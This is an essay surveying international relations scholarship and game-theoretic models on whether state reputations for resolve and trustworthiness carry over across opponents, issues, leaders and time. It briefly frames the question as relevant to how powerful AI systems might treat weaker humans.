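# Whether reputations transfer across contexts: evidence from international relations and what it implies for AI

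## What it means for a reputation to carry over

Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1960s whether a reputation that a state earns in one setting carries over to others. Suppose a powerful state seizes a small neighbour's fishing grounds or breaks a treaty with it, and the neighbour cannot retaliate. A second powerful state, with no stake in the quarrel, is watching and has to decide whether to expect the same behaviour toward a country that can retaliate. It may conclude that a government that cheats the weak will cheat anyone once it sees a chance. Or it may conclude that strong states treat weak ones as they please but treat their equals differently.

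People who think about advanced AI have asked the same question, because powerful AI systems may one day deal with both weaker humans and other AI systems of similar strength. Reputation would give an AI a reason to treat humans well even when they cannot punish it, but only if the other AI systems would judge it by how it treats humans.

### Reputation, resolve and trustworthiness

A reputation is what others believe about an actor's lasting traits based on its past actions. Since it is a belief, it can be wrong, and two governments can hold different beliefs about the same state. Game theorists use the word "type" for the hidden trait that others are trying to infer.

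Political scientists have studied resolve more than any other trait. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, defines it as how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. On their account, resolve depends on how much the state values the issue in dispute and how much it minds the losses that fighting would bring, and outsiders can only estimate both. Resolve differs from strength. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield, but it showed considerable resolve by choosing to fight a stronger opponent, and this was part of the reason it gained politically. A reputation for resolve does not mean that others expect the state to fight over everything. One benefit of such a reputation is that opponents demand less in the first place.

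Credibility is broader than resolve. Yarhi-Milo (Foreign Affairs, 2024) describes it as the perceived likelihood that a nation will follow through on its word, especially on a threat to use force. It also depends on military capability and perceived interests, so a threat can lack credibility even when nobody doubts the government's resolve.

Trustworthiness is the willingness to keep promises and to refrain from exploiting others when exploiting them would be advantageous. The second part matters because a state can exploit a neighbour it has made no promises to.

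A state can have a strong reputation for resolve and a poor one for trustworthiness. North Korea is an example, according to research by Van Jackson summarised in Yarhi-Milo's Foreign Affairs article. Its frequent threats in crises with the United States earned it a reputation for resolve, but its failure to follow through on them also earned it a reputation for inconsistency and dishonesty. An American official could, without contradiction, expect North Korea to stand firm in a confrontation and have no trust in it to keep an agreement.

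A reputation for resolve helps an actor deter others, that is, discourage them from challenging or attacking it. Scholars distinguish general deterrence, before any crisis begins, from immediate deterrence, once one is under way. A reputation for trustworthiness helps an actor reassure others, that is, convince them that its goals are compatible with theirs. The same act can raise one reputation and lower the other. For example, a state that crushes a small neighbour may look harder to push around but also more dangerous to live beside.

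### Five kinds of transfer

A reputation transfers when people use an actor's conduct in one context to predict its conduct in another. The contexts can differ in several ways, which everyday arguments about reputation tend not to distinguish.

One difference is the opponent. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many analysts suggested that Vladimir Putin had inferred from earlier episodes that the United States and the rest of NATO lacked resolve. Foreign Affairs lists the episodes they had in mind: weak sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain in 2018, and then the chaotic American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. Over Crimea and the poisoning, Western governments were responding to Russia itself, so an inference from those episodes to Ukraine involves no change of opponent. In Afghanistan Russia was only an observer,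 a state that watched an interaction without taking part in it. The Afghan part of the argument therefore needs a reputation to pass from one opponent to another, and the rest of it does not. (All of it may be beside the point. Yarhi-Milo allows that Putin's own ambitions could account for the invasion.)

The issue can change too. A state that gives way over a border may or may not give way over trade, or over who governs an ally. Sometimes the issues are very different. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers, and according to Yarhi-Milo, this domestic act raised Soviet leaders' opinion of his resolve.

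That example also shows why a change of leader is a separate problem. Soviet officials had reason to expect the same trait in the president who took office in 1989 if they attributed it to the United States, but not if they attributed it to Reagan personally. Similarly, foreign governments may hold a country's bad reputation against a new government that hopes to start afresh.

Time can also weaken a reputation's relevance, even when the same leader faces the same opponent over the same issue. Whatever made a state resolute or trustworthy can change, so observers should learn less from old conduct than from recent conduct. It is hard to know how fast old conduct loses its value as evidence. For their main statistical measure, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed that an episode counts fully in the year after it happens, loses a tenth of that weight each year, and counts for nothing after a decade.

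The case of the powerful state and its small neighbour concerns transfer from weak opponents to strong ones. A state's reasons for behaving well change with the balance of power. Fear of retaliation restrains a strong state when it deals with an equal but hardly restrains it when it deals with a weak neighbour. A government that watches the neighbour suffer can attribute the act to the strong state's character (a dispositional explanation) or to the circumstances (a situational one). Both explanations are available in every kind of transfer, but choosing between them is especially awkward here because the circumstance that explains the bad conduct, the victim's helplessness, will be absent when the state faces a strong opponent.

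Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the others, though a single case, such as the Falklands War, can easily seem to support them all. Argentina's military government invaded the islands in 1982, confident that Britain would not respond with force. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, drew this conclusion from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia, where in his view Britain had made a deal and abandoned its own subjects. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo correctly use the case to show that past conduct can shape a decision to start a crisis. Argentina had not been involved in either episode, so the inference carried over to a new opponent. Suez had happened twenty-six years and several prime ministers earlier, so the inference also carried across time and leaders. But it stayed within a single issue, Britain's attachment to the remains of its empire, so the case doesn't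 show whether conduct over colonies would have changed expectations about, say, the defence of West Germany. Nor does it show whether reputations transfer from weak opponents to strong ones, since Argentina was much weaker than Britain. The inference also proved wrong, as Britain sent a task force and fought.

*Fighting for Credibility*, an article on American conflicts with far weaker opponents from the Gulf War to the Syrian crisis of 2013, has much the same limit. It argues that reputations for resolve can transfer and that they played a part in Syria. Because these opponents were all weak, the article can show transfer from one weak opponent to another, but not whether Moscow or Beijing learned anything from the same events.

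Statistical work gives a more direct reason to keep the kinds apart, because a reputation can carry over strongly in one way and weakly in another within the same data. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found that a record of backing down stayed with a state after the responsible leader had left office. The same record carried over much less between issues. Yielding over territory was far more strongly associated with later challenges over territory than yielding over other matters was. The result on leaders alone therefore doesn't show that a state's reputation carries over in every respect.

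### The claim that commitments are interdependent

The boldest view of transfer comes from early deterrence theory, Cold War thinking about how to prevent attack by threatening a response. Its best-known statement is in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of the American strategist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubts that the United States would fight for California, but many people doubted that it would fight a nuclear power for France or Berlin. Part of Schelling's answer to how the United States could make such a threat believable is that "our threats are interdependent". He argues that the United States has to react in one place because Soviet leaders would otherwise stop believing what it said about the next.

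Schelling illustrates the reasoning with a deliberately absurd case in which Washington lets the Soviet Union have California. Washington could not then persuade Moscow that the same principle didn't apply to Oregon, Florida or Maine, and if it fought for Texas, the Soviets could complain of a broken promise. On this view, deterrence abroad works by giving distant places some of California's status. This reasoning can commit a state to helping people it owes nothing. When Schelling discusses a possible Chinese attempt to destroy the Indian army in 1962, the American interest in helping India is mainly to restrain China and to maintain confidence in American deterrence as far away as Europe, and India's own claim on American help plays little part.

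Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo explain that, under the strong version of the theory, how a state behaves toward country A in a territorial dispute in Asia will influence how country B behaves toward that state in a possible dispute over a regime in Europe. The reputation is supposed to carry over even though the opponent, region and issue have all changed. This would be a general reputation, which affects all of an actor's relationships, as opposed to a partial one, which affects only the relationship in which the actor earned it.

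Schelling's claim in the chapter is more limited than that. The audience is nearly always the leaders of the Soviet Union and Communist China, so most of the examples show a reputation carrying over from one place to another among the same observers. Schelling writes that it would be bad enough for Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians to think Americans immoral or cowardly, but far worse to lose face with the Soviets. Schelling also doubts that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it can with Britain, however many treaties it signed, which means that some commitments reveal more than others. The reputation in question is for resolve, and Schelling says little about whether Soviet leaders would trust a country more or less because of how it treated small states.

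Policymakers reasoned this way both before and after the theory was developed. In 1950 President Harry Truman defended the intervention in Korea by arguing that inaction there would encourage further attacks elsewhere. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for remaining in Vietnam to America's reputation and only 30 percent to the direct stakes. Many people died in wars justified partly by a theory of transfer that hardly anyone had tested at the time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who think reputations matter, concede that the theory won acceptance for its clear logic and firm policy advice, and that the strong form of interdependence was more an assumption than a conclusion.

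### Three positions, and how far scholars have converged

Scholars have since given three answers. Schelling argued that reputations for resolve travel widely, so a retreat anywhere invites trouble elsewhere. A second view, which gained ground after the Cold War through historical case studies by Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, is that such reputations hardly form at all, because leaders explain an opponent's retreat by its circumstances or look only at its present power and interests. President Barack Obama spoke in a similar spirit in 2016, when he defended his decision not to strike Syria by calling proving that you are willing to bomb someone "just about the worst reason to use force". The third answer is that reputations carry over to the extent that the contexts are similar. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo proposed this as a hypothesis, measuring similarity by the countries, issues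 and leaders involved, and their results broadly support it.

The view that reputations carry over between similar situations is probably a sensible compromise for resolve, but it leaves open how observers judge which situations are similar. A government that watches a strong state bully a weak one might take the episode as evidence of how that state treats anyone it can bully, or of how great powers treat small countries. It learns much about its own prospects only if it draws the first conclusion.

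Scholars have moved closer to agreeing that reputation matters. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020, in print 2021), a review article by Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler, describes a wave of recent books as an important step toward that consensus. The books have also begun to specify the conditions under which observers are most likely to draw on past conduct. Casler has said more bluntly elsewhere that what we know fits neither the "claims of doomsayers" nor the view that there is nothing to see. One caveat is that Yarhi-Milo is a party to the dispute as well as a reviewer of it. The agreement that the review reports is also modest, since it leaves open how far a given reputation reaches.

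Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler find this literature thin on the psychology of the perceiver, the person who has to decide what an act means. This gap matters for a strong state watching another state deal with weak ones. Yarhi-Milo points out, for example, that an observer concerned with American resolve could read the withdrawal from Afghanistan as weakness, while one concerned with whether presidents do what they say could read it as a campaign promise kept.

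They also complain that the field has concentrated on resolve and neglected other reputations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do cite studies that found reputations for honesty, and others that found effects of reputation in alliances, sovereign debt and economic sanctions. But the largest body of evidence is about whether a state will fight, and a strong state that sees another mistreat a weak neighbour mostly wants to know whether it can trust that other state.

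## When one act should inform expectations about another: formal models

Game theorists have worked out what a state's conduct in one setting should lead an observer to expect from it in another, given what the observer already believed and how closely the two settings are connected. To use these models, anyone who expects a reputation to carry over has to specify why it would, and the conclusions depend heavily on those assumptions. The models can't show whether governments actually reason this way.

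### From an act to a belief

Some invented numbers can illustrate the earlier example of the strong state and its weak neighbour. A second strong state, the observer, has a prior belief of 0.5 that the first is a good type rather than a bad type. Good types treat the weak kindly with probability 0.9, and bad types do so with probability 0.3, since even a bad government sometimes finds kindness convenient.

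Now the strong state treats its neighbour kindly. The chance that it is a good type and acts kindly is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it is a bad type and acts kindly is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The total chance of kindness is 0.60, so the observer's updated belief that the state is a good type is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This way of revising a belief is called Bayes' rule. If the state had been harsh, the same calculation would have given 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

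A harsh act changes the observer's beliefs more than a kind one does, because good types are rarely harsh while bad types are fairly often kind. The size of the change depends on how much likelier one type is than the other to act that way. If both types are equally likely to do something, seeing it done tells the observer nothing about type, however dramatic the act is. Fourakis (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about government borrowing. In his model, countries that have recently defaulted have poor reputations because they ran up debt quickly beforehand, and the decision to default adds little.

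So far the observer has learned about the trait that governs how the strong state treats the weak, but it wants to know how that state will treat an equal. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the same trait governs both. Otherwise a separate trait governs conduct toward equals, and the observer's belief about that trait is still 0.5 because it has learned nothing about it. After seeing kindness to the weak, the observer's belief about whichever trait governs conduct toward equals is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. After seeing harshness, it is 0.425. In both cases, the belief moves only a fifth as far from 0.5 as the observer's belief about the trait that governs conduct toward the weak.

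Fear of retaliation weakens the inference even when the trait is certainly the same. If good types cooperate with equals with probability 0.95 and fear raises the probability for bad types to 0.85, the observer initially expects cooperation with probability 0.90. Seeing kindness to the neighbour raises this to 0.925, and seeing harshness lowers it to 0.8625.

| What the observer has seen (invented numbers) | Belief that the state is good toward the weak | Belief that it is good toward equals, given a 0.2 chance of a shared trait | Expected cooperation with equals, given a certainly shared trait |
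|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Kindness | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.925 |
| Harshness | 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.8625 |

With both obstacles present, the forecasts are almost the same, at 0.905 after kindness and 0.8925 after harshness. An observer can therefore be nearly sure that a government is vicious and still expect it to behave well.

The information can still be useful. With full transfer, seeing harshness raises the chance that the strong state will fail to cooperate from 0.10 to 0.1375, an increase of more than a third. If failure means war, the observer may well want to take precautions. The information is much more useful to an observer that fears becoming weak itself. Once it can no longer retaliate, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 apply to it as well. With full transfer, it should then expect good treatment with probability 0.75 after seeing kindness and 0.375 after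 seeing harshness.

### When the actor knows that others are watching

The strong state in this example ignores its audience. But a government that knows others are watching may fight or hold back to shape what they believe. The standard model of this behavior is the chain-store game, devised by the economist Reinhard Selten.

A chain has a monopoly in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to enter the market, and the chain then decides whether to give way or start a price war. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a rival that stays out gets 0. A rival that enters gets *b* if the chain gives way and *b* − 1 if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. The chain gets 0 for giving way, −1 for fighting and more than 1 if the rival stays out. Intuitively, the chain should fight early rivals to deter later ones.

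Selten showed that this intuition fails if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would accept a rival's entry, and the rival, foreseeing this, enters. A price war in the second-to-last town can't influence what happens in the last, so the chain accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Past conduct has no effect because rivals can learn nothing from it.

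Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to giving way. Rivals can tell a tough chain from an ordinary one only by what it does. In the paper's main example, *b* is one half and rivals initially see a 1 in 10 chance that the chain is tough. When *n* towns are left, including its own, a rival stays out if it thinks this chance is greater than *b* to the power *n*. With four towns left, the cut-off is 1 in 16, so a belief of 1 in 10 keeps the rival out. With three left, the cut-off is 1 in 8, so a rival with the same belief enters.

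In equilibrium, the ordinary chain starts a price war at that point with probability one third. If it always fought, rivals would learn nothing from a price war, since both types would start one, and the next rival would enter anyway. If it always gave way, a price war would prove that the chain was tough, so the ordinary chain would gain by starting one. A fight builds the chain's reputation because rivals who see it apply Bayes' rule and raise their belief that the chain is tough from 0.1 to 0.25. If the chain gives way, that belief falls to zero and every later rival enters.

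A tiny doubt about whether the chain is ordinary is enough to produce all this if the game is long. If rivals see only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough, they still stay out while more than ten towns remain, because halving that chance raises the number of towns needed by only one. Kreps and Wilson add, crediting the economist Paul Milgrom, that the effect can survive even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it.

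The threat to fight deters rivals most early in a long game, when they would learn least from an actual price war. An ordinary chain would certainly fight at that stage, just as a tough one would, so a price war would leave the rivals' belief that the chain is tough at 1 in 10. They stay out because they expect either type to fight. A government that watches a strong state crush a small neighbour has the same difficulty judging that state's character. A government that enjoys crushing its neighbour has a reason to do it, but so does an ordinary government that expects more challenges.

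The towns are connected because Kreps and Wilson assume that the chain is either tough in every town or ordinary in every town. If chance decided its toughness separately in each town, at odds that everyone knew, rivals would learn nothing about the next town from a fight in one. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a modeller could get almost any result by picking the right small uncertainty, and they say that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. The effect also depends on how much the chain cares about future profits. An ordinary chain that cares too little gives way to the first rival that enters.

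The outcome also depends on whether the opponent has a reputation of its own to protect. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version with a single rival that plays repeatedly and may itself be tough. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up, and both usually lose money at first. Rivals that play only once have little reason to bluff like this. A show of toughness that deters a series of small opponents may therefore start a long fight with an equal.

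In *Reputation Building in International Relations*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play a game of this kind in the laboratory for real money, varied the number of entrants, and found that people generally do build reputations. This is decent evidence that people respond to the incentive, but weaker evidence about transfer, because the experimenters decide how one round is connected to the next.

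### Hegemons and smaller states

*Reputation and Hegemonic Stability* (Alt, Calvert and Humes, 1988) applied this kind of reasoning to relations between states of different sizes. It examined the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that cooperation among states depends on one dominant power, the hegemon. In some versions of the theory, the hegemon is benevolent and supplies order that benefits everyone, while in others it coerces smaller states into complying.

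Alt and colleagues argue that reputation unifies the two pictures. In their model, smaller states are unsure how willing the hegemon is to punish defiance. As in the chain-store game, the hegemon may punish one state even when doing so harms it, because the others are watching. Once they believe it is tough, it seldom has to punish anyone. Outsiders who see only the peaceful order that follows may think the hegemon is benevolent. The limits of hegemony that other scholars had noticed arise naturally in the model because reputation is at stake. They use OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as their example.

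Another great power will find the hegemon's conduct hard to use as evidence about its character, because the trait in question is toughness toward states that defy it. A great power that sees the hegemon punish a small producer learns something about what would happen if it broke the hegemon's rules itself, but only if the hegemon would dare to treat an equal the same way. It learns very little about whether the hegemon would keep a bargain.

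### Why a reputation for repaying debts may not be enough

In the chain-store game, the same trait shapes behavior in every encounter. Economists who study government debt have examined the opposite case, a partial reputation that matters only to lenders.

Lenders can seldom seize much from a foreign government that stops paying. In 1981, Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz gave the classic explanation for why governments repay anyway, which is that a government that defaults ruins its reputation and can't borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt* (1988), Bulow and Rogoff proved that the threat of losing future loans can't by itself support any lending to a small country.

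Their proof depends on what a country can do after it defaults. Nobody will lend to it, but it can still save, because foreign banks will accept its deposits and courts in the banks' own countries will make the banks honour them. It can also buy insurance abroad by paying in advance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lenders will let a country owe at most 100 on the strength of its reputation, at 5 percent interest. Once it owes 100 it can't borrow more, and it must pay 5 a year just to stay where it is. If it defaults, it can put the first 5 into a foreign account instead. From then on it owes nothing, and it has savings to draw on in a bad year. A real loan might have allowed smaller payments in bad years, which is a kind of insurance. Bulow and Rogoff show that the country can buy at least as much insurance with the money it would otherwise have paid its lenders, and have something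 left over. So it will default when it reaches the limit. The argument works just as well for a limit of 50 or of 10, and lenders who understand this will lend nothing. (Bulow and Rogoff express the limit as a share of the value of the country's future output, so that it can change over time.)

The country does lose its reputation in this model, but the loss doesn't hurt it, because it can buy elsewhere, for cash, everything that the lenders' good opinion brought it. Beyond debt, too, a reputation restrains an actor only if the people who would stop dealing with it supply something it can't easily replace.

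Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, identify two conditions behind the result: the country has only one relationship at stake, and it can earn the market return on savings abroad whatever it has done. Changing either condition can allow reputation to support borrowing again. *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1994) changes the savings condition. If bankers can also break their promises, a government that defaults can't count on getting its deposits back. The government therefore gains lasting benefits from staying on good terms with its bankers, and its reputation can support a large amount of borrowing.

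The 1996 paper addresses the other condition and, with it, whether reputations transfer. Bulow and Rogoff had themselves conjectured that debt might survive if a default damaged a country's other relationships. This requires a general reputation, meaning that trading partners or foreign investors believe that whatever led the government to cheat its bankers could lead it to cheat them too. A country that defaults then loses their cooperation as well as its credit.

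This can support debt only if the benefits of the other relationship last. Lending alone can't keep the country repaying, because the country eventually has only payments left to make and nothing more to gain. If the benefits of trade also ran out, the country could wait until then and default. If the relationship keeps producing gains that savings can't buy, a lender can rely on the country always having something to lose by defaulting.

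Kehoe and Cole assume that reputation transfers and work out what follows, without proving that an exporter or a foreign investor would draw any lesson from a default. In the example of the strong state and its neighbour, this amounts to starting from a high chance of a shared trait, where a sceptic might put it at 0.2. Bulow and Rogoff accept the logic but describe it differently. They say that if default sets off a trade war, the country can borrow up to what the trade war would cost it, as with any other penalty. They do not claim that reputation plays no role in international relations. Their conclusion about reputation that affects only lending has held up fairly well in theory. According to *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (2023), quantitative models in which reputation is the only reason to repay still predict debt limits close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with how much governments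 actually owe.

A strong state's dealings with a weak neighbour are rather like this kind of debt. The neighbour can withdraw its goodwill, but the strong state can usually manage without it. Concern for reputation gives the strong state a reason to behave well only if other strong states would respond and they provide something it can't replace.

### When disputes are too similar

Kreps and Wilson assume that an actor's type never changes, and Bulow and Rogoff assume that bad conduct toward lenders has no consequences outside lending. Sartori's working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) lets how strongly one act informs expectations about another vary. It adapts a model by the economist John Kennan to crises between states.

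A state, the defender, faces two disputes in succession. In each, a challenger offers it a share of whatever they are quarrelling over, and the defender either accepts or fights. Part of the defender's resolve is hidden and may be high or low. Between the disputes it may change, and the probability that it stays the same, which Sartori calls its persistence, lies somewhere between one half and one. High persistence means that the disputes are similar in the respects that matter to the defender. The challenger in the later dispute may be the same state or a new one that watched the earlier dispute. (In Alt and colleagues' model, Sartori notes, today's toughness does not depend on yesterday's, though both are draws from the same source.)

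In an invented example, the prize is worth 100. An irresolute defender expects to get 20 from fighting and a resolute one 80, while the challenger gets nothing from a war. In the later dispute, the challenger can offer 80, which either kind of defender will accept, and keep 20 for certain. It can instead offer 20 and keep 80, but a resolute defender will fight. The low offer is better on average unless the challenger thinks the chance of facing a resolute defender is above 0.75.

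Suppose the defender fought in the earlier dispute and so proved it was resolute then. The challenger now believes the defender is still resolute with probability equal to the persistence. If persistence is 0.7, the challenger makes the low offer anyway, and having fought gains the defender nothing in the later dispute. A reputation can affect the challenger's behaviour only when persistence is above 0.75. This part of the model matches the common-sense view that one dispute is evidence about another only if the two are similar enough.

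But above that floor, greater similarity makes reputations less likely to form. In the earlier dispute, fighting proves resolve only if an irresolute defender would have accepted the same offer. Accepting reveals that the defender is irresolute, and if it is still irresolute in the next dispute, it will be offered 20 where it might have been offered 80. The challenger's earlier offer must make up for that loss. If the defender values the future at nine tenths of the present and persistence is 0.8, the compensation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 60, or about 43, so the challenger must offer about 63 instead of 20. At a persistence of 0.95, it must offer about 71. As the offer needed to test the defender rises, the challenger becomes more inclined to offer enough that even a resolute defender would accept. There is then no fight, and the defender's resolve remains unknown.

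Similarity between disputes makes a fight more informative to observers, but beyond a certain point it also makes such fights rarer. A scholar who found few reputations at work among very similar disputes therefore couldn't conclude that governments were ignoring the past.

Sartori similarly finds that reputations are more likely to form when the same two states expect to meet again, because the challenger can use what it learns from a risky low offer. A challenger that won't be back has no reason to accept extra risk for information that will benefit a stranger. If statistics show that reputations matter mostly between the same two opponents, this may be because revealing tests are rarer elsewhere, even if other states are willing to learn from the tests that do occur.

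The model gives another reason to doubt that small wars can build credibility for large ones. If both sides expect the next dispute to be twice as important, then at a persistence of 0.8 the compensation doubles to about 86. The challenger would have to offer 106, which is more than the whole prize, so no test is possible and no reputation forms. Sartori concludes that Schelling was wrong about American conflicts in Asia, in so far as American leaders already expected Soviet threats to larger interests in Europe. If the larger dispute comes as a surprise, a reputation the defender acquired earlier can still help it, provided that its hidden resolve is likely to have lasted.

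Too much secrecy about resolve can also prevent reputations from mattering. If a resolute defender expected 95 from war instead of 80, an offer it would accept would leave the challenger only 5. The challenger would then risk a low offer unless persistence was above about 0.94.

In this model, a defender that is still resolute in the later dispute gains nothing from its reputation, since it is as happy to fight as to accept 80. Resolute states build reputations because they may not stay resolute. Sartori sees a possible example in 1954, when China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan. The political scientist Thomas Christensen had argued that Mao Zedong saw international trends moving against him and used force to send a political signal rather than to settle the matter militarily. On Sartori's reading, China was trying to establish its resolve before its position got worse, but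 the attempt failed.

Sartori's account fits the finding that conduct carries over better between similar disputes, but she points out that she knew of this evidence when she built the model, so it can't serve as a test. Her claim about expected and unexpected stakes would be the hardest to check, because it depends on what leaders expected when an earlier crisis began. She suggests that finding this out would take detective work on individual cases. Her model covers only resolve. *Reputations and Change in International Relations* (Baser 2024) offers a theory of long-run reputations that covers cooperation as well as conflict, and in which a state's resolve can change without its audience noticing. Models of reassurance address cooperation more directly.

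## What leaders said in private: evidence from archives

Leaders care about their own reputations. Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that fear for the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) points out that even scholars who doubt that reputations form accept that leaders worry about them. But this shows only that leaders expect others to judge them by their past. To learn whether others do, a researcher has to find out what a government was thinking when it tried to predict an opponent's next move. Political scientists who searched historical documents for such predictions found surprisingly few that were based on the opponent's past behavior.

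### Soviet lessons from the Third World

Hopf's 1994 book examines what Soviet leaders learned from their contests with the United States in poorer countries. Of all the historical studies, it comes closest to the case of a strong state watching another deal with weak ones. Hopf studied episodes that turned out well for Moscow (Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua) and others that turned out badly (Ghana in 1966, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada in 1983). If commitments are as interdependent as early deterrence theorists supposed, Soviet leaders should have expected American weakness in places that mattered more after the first group, and firmness after the second.

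Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct on the periphery about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia, according to the summary in *Revisiting Reputation*. Vietnam is the most striking case, because American governments had fought there partly to impress Moscow. In an essay quoted in Appel (2013), *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, Jonathan Mercer describes Hopf's finding that Soviet officials were surprised the United States had sacrificed so much for something they considered marginal to its interests, and did not think it irresolute for abandoning Vietnam.

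This makes sense under Bayes' rule, because a resolute government might well give up a place it hardly needs, so giving it up is weak evidence of irresolution. However, surprise at how much the Americans had sacrificed is itself a reaction to past conduct, and if it changed Soviet estimates of American resolve, it should have raised them. The Vietnam case is therefore good evidence against the claim that one retreat ruins a reputation everywhere, but weaker evidence that observers ignore the past.

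The record was also less uniform than the summary suggests. Hopf called the Middle East a boon for deterrence, though one that showed the theory needed expanding. Something other than reputation may also help explain the missing lessons. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, was committed to a policy of "offensive détente," and new information could hardly change his tightly structured beliefs. He may have learned little from an opponent's record because he learned little from any evidence. But his rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because Gorbachev, whose beliefs were more open to change, did not draw the expected lessons either.

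Another reply is to accept Hopf's result but deny that it is a problem. *Fighting for Credibility*, by the political scientists Frank Harvey and John Mitton, cites George Downs and Michael Jones's argument that a NATO failure in Kosovo or Macedonia would not seriously damage its promise to defend Western Europe, because nobody thinks NATO values the Balkans and Western Europe equally. The states with reason to worry would be small ones that believe NATO values them about as much as the one it abandoned. On this view, Hopf looked for transfer between places that were too different, and a study of what Angola's neighbours concluded might have found it.

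### Welcome and unwelcome acts

In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer compared deterrence theory with social psychology in three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the crisis over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908–09, and the Agadir Crisis of 1911, again over Morocco. In his psychological theory, observers attribute another state's act to its character if they dislike the act, and to its circumstances if they like it. Only an explanation based on character gives them a reason to expect the state to act the same way next time.

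Since an adversary and an ally want opposite things from a state in a crisis, the theory has different implications for each.

| What the observer sees | The observer's reaction | How the observer explains it | Reputation that can form |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary backs down | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
| An adversary stands firm | Unwelcome | Character | Resolve |
| An ally stands firm | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
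| An ally backs down | Unwelcome | Character | Irresolution |

The Bosnian crisis can illustrate this. Russia objected to Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia but gave way in 1909 under German pressure. Germany and Austria-Hungary were pleased, so by Mercer's reasoning they should have attributed the retreat to Russia's circumstances, such as its recent defeat by Japan, and should not have counted on another. Russia's partners France and Britain had more reason to be disappointed, and so to wonder whether Russia tended to back down.

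These predictions leave more room for reputation than the slogans people have drawn from them. A state that retreats can lose its ally's confidence, although its adversary will think no less of it. A state that stands firm can earn a reputation for resolve with its adversary but not with its ally. The theory also implies that if a strong state crushed a small neighbour, governments that disliked the outcome would blame the strong state's character, while those that the outcome suited would find excuses for it.

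Mercer concluded from the crises that leaders' worries about their reputations were often mistaken, and he later made the same argument about the Korean War. When North Korea attacked in 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, believed allies in Western Europe were close to panic as they waited to see whether the United States would act. The documents Mercer cites suggest otherwise. When a colleague called Korea a distant obligation, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, replied that it was still an obligation. French leaders feared the opposite, that American resolve would start a major war over land with little strategic value. Acheson later feared that China's leaders thought the Americans too weak to take a stand, but Mao Zedong believed the United States meant to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

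The Korean case shows convincingly that Acheson misread his audience. It is weaker evidence that an American retreat would not have changed that audience's view of the United States, because the United States fought. American troops had been in combat for months by the time Acheson was worrying about Chinese opinion, and the archives can't show what Mao would have concluded had they stayed at home. Attlee's remark is also indirect evidence, since he was discussing whether an obligation existed, not whether he expected Washington to honour it. The French took American resolve for granted, but that belief may itself have come from earlier American conduct.

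*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) examines how militant Islamists interpreted American and Soviet interventions in Muslim countries from the 1980s onward. It challenges Mercer's claim that no reputation for irresolution forms when the observer wanted the retreat. It also finds that the militants' biases undercut any reputation for resolve when the superpower stood firm, although Mercer's theory predicts that enemies will attribute firmness to character. Yet the article supports his practical advice not to fight wars for reputation. If hostile observers see weakness whatever a country does, fighting won't impress them.

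### Present power and present interests

Daryl Press thinks leaders judge threats more simply, by asking whether an opponent has the power to carry out a threat and enough at stake to want to. He calls this the "current calculus" theory and contrasts it with the "past actions" theory, in which leaders check whether the opponent has kept its earlier commitments.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, compared the two theories using the "appeasement" crises of the 1930s, in which Britain and France gave way to German demands. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted toward Germany. But both theories predict roughly this decline in credibility, because Germany was growing stronger while the Allies were making concessions. Press's conclusion therefore has to rest on the reasons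 German leaders gave.

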